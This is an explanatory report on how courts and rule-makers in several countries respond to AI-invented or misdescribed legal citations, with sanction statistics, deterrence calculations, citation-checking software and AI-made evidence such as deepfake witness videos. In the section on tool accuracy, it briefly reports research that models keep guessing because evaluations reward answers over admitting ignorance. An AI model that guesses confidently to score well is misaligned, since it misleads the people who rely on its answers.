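Until late 2025, English lawyers learned the consequences of citing fake cases mainly from judgments about other lawyers. Since then, courts and rule-makers in several countries have written lawyers' existing duties into forms and practice directions, which are general instructions about how to conduct cases. Most of the new texts add little to those duties but make a breach easier to prove. Several would have made no difference in the cases that prompted them.

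### The Upper Tribunal's claim form

The Upper Tribunal had already changed the form for starting a judicial review, a claim that a public body acted unlawfully, when it decided the cases of Mohammed and Rasheed in November 2025. On the old form, the lawyer signed only to say that the applicant believed the stated facts and that the lawyer was authorised to bring the claim. On the new form, the lawyer must confirm by a statement of truth that every legal authority cited in the form or its attachments exists, can be found at the citation given, and supports the point for which it is cited.

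The judges said that a lawyer who signs the new form when the authorities are false "should ordinarily expect" referral to a regulator. The High Court had already called referral likely in *Ayinde*, so the threshold barely changed. The form makes a bigger difference to what a regulator has to prove. Rasheed's grounds carried only his firm's name, so a judge had to order the firm to say who wrote them. Rasheed then blamed a trainee, an outdated template and his mother's illness, and argued that the cases did in some way support his points. Under the new form, a regulator would start with a signed statement that is false. Anyone can check on a free database in minutes whether a case exists and whether the citation leads to it. The statement is false regardless of who drafted the grounds or with what tool, and the excuses matter only to the penalty.

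The third confirmation is harder to enforce, because lawyers can honestly disagree about what a case supports. But it covers a large part of the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker involved a real authority cited for something it does not say. The two solicitors in the Dudley case, whose authorities seem to have existed, could not truthfully have signed the second or third part of such a statement.

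A false statement does not by itself prove dishonesty, because a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may sincerely believe that the cases exist. But if he signs knowing that he has not checked, he knows he cannot vouch for them. That is close to what Judge Failla counted as bad faith in New York, and a regulator could more easily call it reckless than careless. The form would be stronger if it also made the lawyer confirm that he had looked up and read each case, because he would know whether that was true.

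The new form would probably not have prevented either of the cases before the judges. Rasheed told them that a colleague had filled in the old form and signed it in his name, and a longer statement of truth is unlikely to deter people who sign them for each other. Mohammed's fake case was in an appeal, which the judicial review form does not cover, although the judges said they would amend other forms and directions too. The new wording is more likely to help a lawyer who reads what he signs and does not know that chatbots invent cases, because it lists exactly what to check.

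### The Civil Justice Council's review

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on whether lawyers who use AI to prepare court documents need new rules. The group, chaired by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on 17 February 2026. An update followed on 30 June, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the final report came out at the end of October with 15 recommendations. These are not yet rules, because the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of the civil courts, would first have to turn them into a practice direction.

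| Subject | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case (pleadings) and skeleton arguments | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Same |
| Witness statements | For trial: lawyer declares that AI did not generate or reword the evidence. Otherwise: none | Witness of fact declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance. Lawyer's own statement: none |
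| Expert reports | Expert names the tools and explains their use, except for tasks such as transcription | Expert declares any AI influence on the substance, in enough detail for others to test it |
| Permission to use AI | A rule letting parties apply might help | No requirement to ask |
| People without lawyers | Outside the group's remit | Council and rule committee to consider guidance urgently |

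The group gave practical reasons against new rules for pleadings. Lawyers already answer to regulators for what they file. AI is entering so many legal tools that it may soon be difficult to tell when someone has used it, and declaring its use could prompt questions from judges and delay cases. The members disagreed about whether AI research software should concern them. Most respondents to the consultation also thought new rules for pleadings unnecessary, and the group reported "a high degree of alignment" on this in the update, quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026).

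Witness statements are different because the court wants the witness's own words, and an AI tool can change the emphasis of someone's evidence without anyone noticing. The interim proposal made the lawyer responsible for the declaration and covered even rephrasing. In the final version, the witness makes the declaration and the test is AI's effect on the content, so a witness could use a transcription tool and still sign. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the group said it was concerned with the result and not with the tool.

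On experts, the group cited a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20 per cent of whom had used AI in that role, and the American case *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert drafted his report with AI and accidentally included false material. Some barristers objected that an expert might treat naming the tool as a substitute for checking its conclusions. That is a real risk, but an opponent who knows about the tool can at least ask about it in cross-examination. Early in November, before the rule committee had acted, an English judge told expert witnesses to be open about using AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

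The recommendations do much less about fake citations. Forey's name was on her grounds in *Ayinde*, and they still cited fake cases. In Rasheed's case, naming the lawyer would have helped only by sparing the judge from having to make an order to find out who wrote the grounds. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor Abid Hussain put his client's AI research into his own witness statement. The final report exempts a solicitor's own statement unless he gives it as a witness of fact, so Hussain would probably not have had to declare anything.

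The planned practice direction may be more useful than the declarations. The group wants it to set out in one place the lawyer's duty to check, the responsibility for AI output and the existing sanctions. Lawyers are more likely to consult a practice direction than a long judgment from 2025. But *Ayinde* did not stop the rise in fake citations at the Upper Tribunal, so a clearer statement of the same duties may not change much either.

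The new text would also cover only civil cases. Extradition appeals come under the Criminal Procedure Rules, so it would not apply to an extradition appeal like *Tobosaru*, in which the Crown Prosecution Service cited nonexistent cases. In the summer the Court of Appeal suggested that the committee responsible for those rules consider regulating AI, after a witness in a rape trial had used it to prepare for cross-examination.

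The largest gap is people without lawyers, who account for most of the UK cases that Matthew Lee has recorded. The working group could not make rules for them because its terms of reference covered only lawyers and experts. In its interim report, it suggested a declaration that would at least alert the judge, but acknowledged that people might ignore it. Its final recommendation was that the council and the rule committee take up the subject "as a matter of urgency". Birss, who is about to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, has separately suggested a strict page limit for people without lawyers. This would save judges time, but people could still cite fake cases in a short document.

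### Declaring AI use or vouching for citations

The Bar Council, which represents nearly 18,000 barristers in England and Wales, is the main defender of the existing system. In its response to the consultation, it argued that barristers are personally responsible for a document whether they, a colleague or a program drafted it, so further rules would duplicate their duties. It also saw no principled reason to make lawyers disclose AI research when they do not have to disclose using Westlaw, which increasingly contains AI.

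Other lawyers' groups agreed. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, in its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), thought a declaration would conflict with the UK's "pro-innovation approach". Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026) predicted side disputes over how much technological help a lawyer must disclose, a prediction David Coale had also made to the Fifth Circuit in 2023. The English judiciary's guidance of October 2025 also says that lawyers who use AI responsibly do not normally need to mention it.

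Some American courts, by contrast, require people to disclose their use of generative AI. Since September 2024, the local rules of the Northern District of Texas have required anyone who writes a brief with generative AI to say so on the first page under a separate heading. A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, also requires lawyers and unrepresented litigants who use generative AI to identify the passages it produced, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that every citation is accurate.

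On disclosure, the Bar Council has the better argument. If most lawyers use AI, a judge learns little from being told that one of them did. Disclosure also depends on people knowing that AI was used and being honest about it. Mohammed thought that he had clicked on Google's AI mode by accident, two of the three lawyers in *Johnson* did not know that their colleague had used ChatGPT, and Forey denied using AI at all. None of them would have declared it. The Institute for Justice objected to the Fifth Circuit's rule for this reason, that only careful lawyers would declare their use.

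The case against a duty to vouch for citations is much weaker, and the Bar Council partly conceded this. If the council wanted some declaration, the Bar Council said, wording like that used in New South Wales might be appropriate, because it sets out what a lawyer must do anyway. If that is true, signing adds almost nothing to an honest barrister's duties, and a false signature makes a careless one easier to discipline. The Bar Council also said that at least some rules, practice directions or guidance were necessary because courts cannot assume that lawyers understand AI. Birmingham Law Society preferred guidance to a rule, but its suggested text would have lawyers independently verify every authority, quotation and proposition before filing.

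The New South Wales wording comes from a practice note, SC Gen 23, issued by the state's Chief Justice for its Supreme Court. An author who has used AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the text that all citations and references exist, are accurate and are relevant. Affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content. In exceptional cases a party may ask permission to use AI for an exhibit, but must give details of how it would be used.

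The weakness of this rule is that it applies only if the author has used AI. The lawyer in *Valu*, the federal migration case, knew that he had used ChatGPT, so a rule like this would have made him either check his citations or state something false. But a lawyer who signs a colleague's draft without knowing that it was made with AI has no reason to think that the rule applies. The Upper Tribunal's form avoids this problem by covering every authority, whatever its source, much as Judge Rodriguez and Maura Grossman had proposed to the Fifth Circuit. The form is also a better model because it requires authorities to support the lawyer's claim, not just to be relevant, and a real case on the right subject can contradict that claim.

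A duty to vouch for cases also requires a person to check them. Demir tested whether models notice when the correct description of a case is missing. Each of 5,314 passages from American judgments cited a case and came with a list of possible descriptions of what that case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct description with one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six language models still chose a wrong description between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. Demir also tested four specialised models that return probabilities instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong description 30 per cent of the time, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct descriptions.

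Demir used cheaper models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest ones may do better. Even so, the result counts against relying on a second AI to check the first, as Feldman did when he ran his brief through three rounds of AI review. Demir did find that accepting the best language model's answer only when a specialised model agreed halved its wrong citations. The software can therefore help lawyers choose which cases to check first, but they still have to read the cases.

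### Ireland's warning to litigants

The president of Ireland's High Court, David Barniville, issued a practice direction that came into effect in September 2026. Its warning covers litigants as well as lawyers. The possible sanctions include costs, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations* (2026).

Irish judges could already penalise misconduct through costs orders, so the direction mainly adds notice, which could affect individual cases. The Colorado court spared Al-Hamim partly because no appeals court in the state had ruled on AI-invented cases. An Irish litigant who cites one now will find it harder to argue that he had no warning.

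Lawyers read practice directions, but someone suing without a lawyer may not know that they exist, so a practice direction is less likely to stop that person from misusing AI. A notice on the claim form would reach people like Felicity Harber more reliably.

### California and Texas

California now requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, and these must address invented output. Separately, the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, has proposed changing its rule on candour to the court so that lawyers would have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

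The court rule targets problems like the one in Judge Neals's chambers, where an intern ignored an existing policy. In California's dog custody case, the fake law came from a lawyer's draft order, so a policy would have helped only if it made judges check the cases cited in such drafts, a requirement that has little to do with who uses AI.

The proposed candour duty would change more. California's present rule forbids lawyers to *knowingly* make false statements of law, and a lawyer who believed a chatbot has not done that. German regulators face the same obstacle. A duty to verify would remove this obstacle, because regulators would need to prove only that the lawyer did not check.

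The change would also apply in California's federal courts where local rules adopt the state's professional conduct rules. In *Hill v. Workday*, for example, Webb's fault would still have been a failure to supervise, but the lawyer who used Westlaw's AI tool would have broken the new duty directly. It is less clear whether the duty would have changed her behaviour, since she already risked sanctions under the court's own rules.

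The Texas proposal would treat a signature on a filing as a representation that the citations, quotations and descriptions of court decisions in it are not fabricated. Like the Upper Tribunal's form, it does not depend on whether anyone used AI. If such a rule had applied to criminal appeals, the judges in *Ex parte Lee*, who suspected AI but did not ask, would not have needed to know where the fake cases came from, though they would still have had to decide to act.

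The word "fabricated" may also not cover some misrepresented authorities. A lawyer who misreads a real case and overstates it has arguably made a mistake rather than fabricated anything, but under the Upper Tribunal's wording, the test is whether the case supports the point.

### What legislatures have done

Legislatures have mostly left the regulation of AI use in lawyers' filings to the courts. The main exception is California's SB 574, which the state Senate passed in January 2026. The Senate's version required lawyers to take reasonable steps to check AI output and correct invented material. It also barred them from filing documents with citations that the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified. The appeals court in *Noland* had already told California lawyers to read everything they cite, so this ban would write an existing judicial warning into statute.

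The strictest of the 2026 tests, and the easiest to apply to conduct like that in *Mata*, requires lawyers to have personally read the cases they cite. LoDuca knew he had not read the cases in his brief, so under this test his belief that Schwartz had found real ones would not have excused him.

The same bill also prohibited arbitrators, whom parties appoint to decide disputes privately, from delegating their decisions to generative AI. A court's inherent power covers its own proceedings but not the daily conduct of a private arbitration, so judges could not easily have imposed this rule themselves.

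The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers judges' use of AI but not lawyers' briefs. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Companies that supply these systems must meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not in this category. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a human must make the final decision.

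The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The requirements would fit a product sold to courts for drafting judgments better than the kind of mistake Wingate and Neals reported, because the Act classifies a system mainly by the purpose its supplier intends, and their staff had used general tools that anyone can open in a browser.

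## Have the sanctions reduced fake citations?

Courts impose sanctions and add declarations to their forms because they expect people to check their citations if they face consequences. The largest body of evidence on whether people do is the database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin was teaching the limits of language models when he noticed how little data there was.

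### The counts

In late May 2025 the database held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month, according to Willison (2025). It held about 160 on 1 July. At the end of December, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712, about 90 per cent of them from that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,398 in May 2026. Demir found 2,203 in October, 1,264 of them from 2026, and Robert reported 2,334 on 23 November.

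The British figures rose just as steeply. Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases on 19 February 2025. His tracker had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 on 28 October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. The two totals don't conflict, because the Bureau's search covered undisclosed AI use and AI-written witness statements as well as fake law, while Lee's tracker covers the whole UK over several years and includes suspected cases.

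Willison had hoped that publicity for an early case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, and Lee had thought that better technology would have made it a minor problem by now.

The growth in cases may have stopped in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

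The quarterly figures are provisional, though, because Charlotin keeps finding old decisions. At the end of December 2025 he had 712 cases. By October 2026 he had 939 from before 2026, roughly a third more. If he finds another 86 decisions from the third quarter of 2026, an increase of 23 per cent, that quarter will match the present figure for the first quarter. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable, since he has had the least time to find those cases. Decisions also come after the filings they discuss, sometimes by months. Feldman filed his first bad brief in *Flycatcher* in June 2025, and Judge Failla ruled in February 2026. The data are therefore stronger evidence of a levelling-off than of a fall.

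### Why a rising count does not show that sanctions fail

The number of recorded cases is the product of five things:

recorded cases = filings × share prepared with AI × share of those that contain a fake × share of fakes that someone detects × share of detections that lead to a published decision

Sanctions act mainly on the third term, by making people check. Suppose they work well, and that over the same period AI use spreads and judges become more alert. With invented numbers:

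| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Share prepared with AI | 5% | 30% |
| Share of those that contain a fake | 20% | 10% |
| Share of fakes detected | 20% | 40% |
| Share of detections in a published decision | 50% | 50% |
| **Recorded cases** | **100** | **660** |

People who use AI have become twice as careful, yet recorded cases have risen more than sixfold. The number of fakes that reach the court has also risen, from 1,000 to 3,300, so judges are right to think the problem is getting worse. Recorded cases could also fall without any drop in fakes, if judges tired of writing about them and began to ignore them.

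In the United States, *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 per cent before generative AI to 16.94 per cent afterwards. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a larger study from MIT and the University of Southern California, which found that suits filed without a lawyer nearly doubled after ChatGPT became popular and that about one complaint in five contained AI-generated text.

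The rise in the share of filings prepared with AI is clear enough, but the exact share is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how researchers calibrated AI-detection software on filings from Charlotin's database, which they could be confident involved AI. They estimated that AI had helped to draft more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, against almost none in 2022. Before calibration, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's success rate from 70.3 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

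Lawyers are also using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

Almost nothing is known about the last two terms. Detection is well short of complete, since the opposing lawyers in *Noland* missed the fakes, and so did the judges who signed orders containing them. Publication is also patchy. An analysis for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, left out a lawyer whom judges had grilled about hallucinations at a hearing, because the judges had not yet written an opinion.

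Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) called the 719 cases then in the database a drop in the ocean of American litigation. The current total is still small by comparison. Charlotin counted 1,273 cases worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, while Americans file about 15 million civil cases in state courts alone over the same length of time. But this comparison cannot show that the problem is small, because the count leaves out undetected fakes.

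### What data would answer the question

A random audit would remove most of the uncertainty. Researchers would sample filings from each quarter since 2022, check every citation, and count the fakes whether or not a judge had noticed them. Comparing the result with published decisions from the same courts would show what share of fakes becomes public. The sample would need older filings too, because people also get citations wrong. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found more than ten genuine human typos in appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021.

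An audit alone would not separate the effect of sanctions from that of better software. To do that, researchers could compare a court that had imposed a severe sanction, such as the Alabama court in *Johnson v. Dunn*, with similar courts that had not. Lawyers in both places use the same tools, so a difference that appeared after the sanction would probably be due to it. But news of *Johnson* spread well beyond Alabama, so the comparison would understate the effect.

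An easier test is already possible because Charlotin records who filed each fake citation. Courts have imposed severe sanctions mostly on lawyers, whereas better models help everyone. If sanctions explain the 2026 figures, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than cases involving people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues found that unrepresented litigants' share of the total had risen every year, which fits that explanation, but lay people were also taking up AI quickly in those years.

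Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the administrative office of the federal courts, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would be worth having, but it would only improve how sanctions are published. Even a complete list would leave out every fake citation that nobody caught.

### How often the tools are wrong

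The hallucination rate of 17 to 33 per cent that the Ninth Circuit cited in *LNU* comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), which tested commercial legal research tools. These tools search a legal database and write an answer from what they find. The researchers registered their method in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. Demir compares this rate with an earlier test in which general chatbots hallucinated on at least 58 per cent of legal questions.

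Neither figure is a rate of invented cases, because Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that cited a real source for something it does not support. A tool that searches a database is much more likely to make that mistake than to invent a case. The products and their advertising have changed since the test. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises Charlotin's finding that most of the main vendors overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

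Liu and colleagues tested eight successive free ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fake only if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25 per cent for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the same study, describes new models as hallucinating "often more than before", which is true compared with mid-2024 but not with 2023.

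The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had since been cited over 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. A lawyer might recognise a famous case, or notice that it sounds wrong, but has to look up an obscure one.

This complicates Charlotin's explanation for the 2026 figures. Because courts rule some time after a brief is filed, many of the decisions from early 2026 concern briefs written in late 2025, when the default free model was doing worse than the one from a year earlier. Paid models and tools that search the web before answering may have improved since then, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old. But nobody has published the same test on current models, so the claim that better models caused the decline is plausible but unproven.

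Demir's October 2026 test, which sometimes left the right description of a case out of the options, gives some sign of progress. Of the six language models tested, GPT-4o-mini, an old one, did worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, choosing a wrong description less than half as often, though its result was still bad. Demir cites research by Kalai and colleagues, who attribute the continued guessing to how developers evaluate models. Developers mostly count right answers, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

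### The harder error

The 933 matters involving misrepresented authority make up about 42 per cent of the matters Demir counted. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, show why such errors are hard to catch. A person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks an AI tool whether she has 30 days to appeal. She gets the answer yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Anyone who only looks up the citation will find nothing wrong. This mistake would only make her hurry, but the reverse mistake would make her miss the deadline and lose the appeal.

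The same problem arises when the authority is out of date, comes from another state, or is a dissent that the tool presents as the ruling. The checker has to know some law to notice any of these.

The Fifth Circuit suggested in *Fletcher* that errors are moving from invented cases to misdescribed ones. If so, a smaller share of errors will be detected, and the recorded total will fall even if filings are no more accurate than before. Sanctions could cause this shift as easily as better models could, because a lawyer who fears a fine for citing a fake case has a reason to confirm that each case exists, but much less reason to read it.

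### What penalty would make checking pay?

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose an AI-drafted brief has 15 citations and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to check them, so checking costs $600. An unchecked brief contains a fake 10 per cent of the time, and someone catches half of the fakes. A lawyer who skips the check will then face a penalty 5 per cent of the time. If he cares only about money, he will check when 5 per cent of the penalty is more than $600, which means that the penalty must exceed $12,000. In general:

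penalty needed = cost of checking ÷ (chance of a fake × chance that someone catches it)

If the tools improve and only 2 per cent of unchecked briefs contain a fake, a lawyer who doesn't check will be caught 1 per cent of the time, and the penalty must exceed $60,000 to deter this. Better tools therefore make the remaining errors harder to deter.

| Situation | Cost of checking | Chance of an error | Chance caught | Penalty needed |
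|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $600 | 10% | 50% | $12,000 |
| Better tool | $600 | 2% | 50% | $60,000 |
| Free chatbot of late 2025 | $600 | 64% | 50% | $1,875 |
| Lawyer who believes the risk is 0.5% | $600 | 0.5% (believed) | 50% | $240,000 |
| Misdescribed real case, half an hour's reading each | $2,250 | 10% | 10% | $225,000 |
| Software looks up the citations | $60 | 10% | 50% | $1,200 |
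| Software and a better tool | $60 | 2% | 50% | $6,000 |

The usual American fine of $1,000 to $5,000 is well below the first two thresholds. But a fine is rarely the whole penalty. A judgment that names the lawyer stays online, where future clients can find it, and a referral can lead to suspension. For a lawyer who expects a $5,000 fine, the total reaches $12,000 if he values his reputation at $7,000, and most lawyers surely value theirs more highly. Even $60,000 is possible, since a lawyer who earns $120,000 a year would lose that much in a six-month suspension. So the English practice of small costs orders and near-automatic referral may deter lawyers as effectively as large American fines, at least if the regulators act.

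The third row suggests that most of the lawyers who got caught were not making this calculation. If each citation from GPT-5.1 has a 6.57 per cent chance of being fake, and the errors are independent, a brief with 15 of them has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would make the real figure lower. A $1,875 penalty should be enough to deter a lawyer from pasting in a free chatbot's citations, but people kept doing it even though many courts were already fining more than that.

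The most likely reason lawyers still file fake citations despite the sanctions is that they underestimate the risk. Schwartz in *Mata* thought ChatGPT was a search engine and so saw no risk, and no penalty deters a person who sees no risk. A salesman had told Webb, the firm owner in *Hill v. Workday*, that the tool could not hallucinate. A lawyer who thinks the risk is 0.5 per cent when it is really 10 per cent would need a penalty twenty times larger to be deterred as much as one who knows the true risk. Correcting the belief is far easier than raising the fine twentyfold, so the publicity around the early sanctions may have done more good than the fines themselves. Publicity has limits too, because a lawyer can know that chatbots invent cases and still think that his own tool, or his own ability to spot fakes, is better than most.

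Time pressure also discourages checking, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. If two hours of checking the night before a deadline would make a filing late, those hours cost much more than $600.

The $60,000 fine in the second row is also not a recommendation, because at a 2 per cent error rate lawyers would spend $30,000 on checking for every fake they kept out of court, which is more than most fakes cost the opponent and the judge. The stronger argument for checking is that lawyers have to read the cases anyway to know whether they help the client. Fines can do little to make lawyers read carefully, because no judge will impose the $225,000 in the fifth row on a lawyer for misreading a real case.

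### Making checking cheaper

Cutting the cost of a check by nine-tenths has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by ten, and it doesn't hurt anyone. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, that let anyone compare AI output with real court records. Free tools matter even more than the calculation suggests for people without lawyers, because commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search, according to Liu and colleagues.

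It is less clear how far software can be trusted to check citations on its own. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and asked AI agents, which could search legal databases and the web, to find them. All the agents except the one built on the smallest model caught more than 80 per cent of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The agent that found the most errors, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4 per cent of them, including 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misdescribed rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right in about three-quarters of its warnings but missed more than a third of the errors.

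A larger share of the software's warnings would probably be false in ordinary briefs, because fakes are much rarer there than in this test, where the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts.

Many false alarms come from gaps in the free data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup on CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of them, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere, wrongly flagged 25 per cent. Canada has less of this problem because CanLII, a free database run by the country's law societies, has nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001. No free American service is complete enough to settle whether a case exists, but one Canadian tribunal has said that checking this takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

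Checking what a case decided is also getting cheaper. The specialised models in Demir's test cost less than seven cents per thousand questions. At that price, a firm could screen every citation in every draft and have a person check the doubtful ones. The firm would save money because nobody would read the rest, but some of the errors would be among them.

Courts could use the same software to raise the chance of detection. If a clerk's office ran every filing through a checker and a person reviewed the warnings, the office would find nearly all invented cases, and the penalty needed in the starting case would fall from $12,000 to about $6,000. The clerks could also count the fakes per thousand filings, a figure that Charlotin's database cannot supply.

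## AI-made evidence and the problem of detection

Courts publish their decisions, so software can catch nearly every invented case. A thorough search that finds no record of a cited case is close to proof that it is fake. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the CPS disclosed a record on 7 October 2026 that cited *R v J*. The boy's lawyers found that there was no such case, and the judges ruled on 29 October. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, but nobody had to establish that to prove that the case did not exist.

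There is no public record of everything people say and do, so when someone produces a recording of a phone call, the opposing party cannot look up the call to show that it never happened. They can look for flaws in the recording, check the device and date stored in the file, ask who made the recording and how it reached the court, or prove that the speaker was somewhere else. Flaws are becoming rarer as AI generators improve, and the file's data is easy to edit. Tracing the recording's origin and proving that the speaker was elsewhere work as well as they ever did, but they need witnesses.

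### A witness who barely moved

Maridol Mendones and her fellow plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield in a California housing dispute. In March 2025 they asked for judgment without a trial and supported the request with videos and images. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had altered or created nine of the exhibits.

The judge compared two videos that supposedly showed a witness, Geri Haas, with another video of Haas that looked genuine. EDRM, an organisation that sets standards for handling electronic evidence, quotes the judge's finding that the two videos had looping footage and no facial expressions. The judge also described the people in the videos as monotone and "generally robotic", according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. At a hearing in June, Mendones said that some of the witnesses were dead or that she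 could not contact them.

In July Kolakowski issued a show-cause order with a list of questions. Mendones tried to shift the blame for one video to Haas. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the judge answered that the file's metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, while Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone. This undermined Mendones's explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone could have made the video with another program or edited the metadata.

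Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit in September under California's equivalent of Rule 11. PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference* explains that she thought a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI but not proved it, and she refused in November.

They had a point, since no expert had examined the files and Kolakowski accepted that the court could not do a forensic analysis itself. But she did not need to identify the program, because anyone offering a witness's testimony must be able to show that the witness gave it, and she had given them two months to do so.

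The fakes were crude. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face on which little moved except the lips, and a jarring cut after which the movements repeated. Today's video generators would probably leave none of those signs. Without them, Kolakowski would have had only Mendones's remark about the missing witnesses, which a more careful liar would not have made. Because the fakes were testimony, Cushman & Wakefield could still have asked to question Haas in person. With a fake recording of a threat or a car crash, the only person to question may be the one it incriminates, who would deny it even if it were real.

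### An expert's missing articles

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception online. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not find one of the articles he cited. Hancock then admitted that two of his sources did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o while drafting, and explained that it had generated references where he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to himself.

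In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was an honest mistake, but she refused to consider the declaration or let the attorney general file a corrected one because the errors had destroyed Hancock's credibility with her. She used the ordinary power to exclude unreliable evidence and did not fine anyone. She also suggested that a lawyer's reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI.

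Anyone could have found these fakes with a search, because academic journals, like courts, publish what they accept. A newer model that looks up its sources would have given Hancock real articles, and the plaintiffs would have found nothing to object to. If the model had also supplied part of his reasoning, nobody would have known unless he said so. The English proposal for experts' declarations tries to address this problem.

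### The police officer's prompt

Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty in England to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade, and damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. Before sentencing, the prosecution gave the judge a victim personal statement that a police officer had generated with Microsoft Copilot. In these statements, victims describe how a crime has affected them.

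*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reproduces the officer's instructions. The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for a statement that would put the offence in the higher harm category of the sentencing guideline and "make a judge or reader weep". In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and held that prosecutors should never rely on a statement prepared in this way, but it did not reduce the sentence. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and used only two facts from it, both of which came from the victim's interview: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her.

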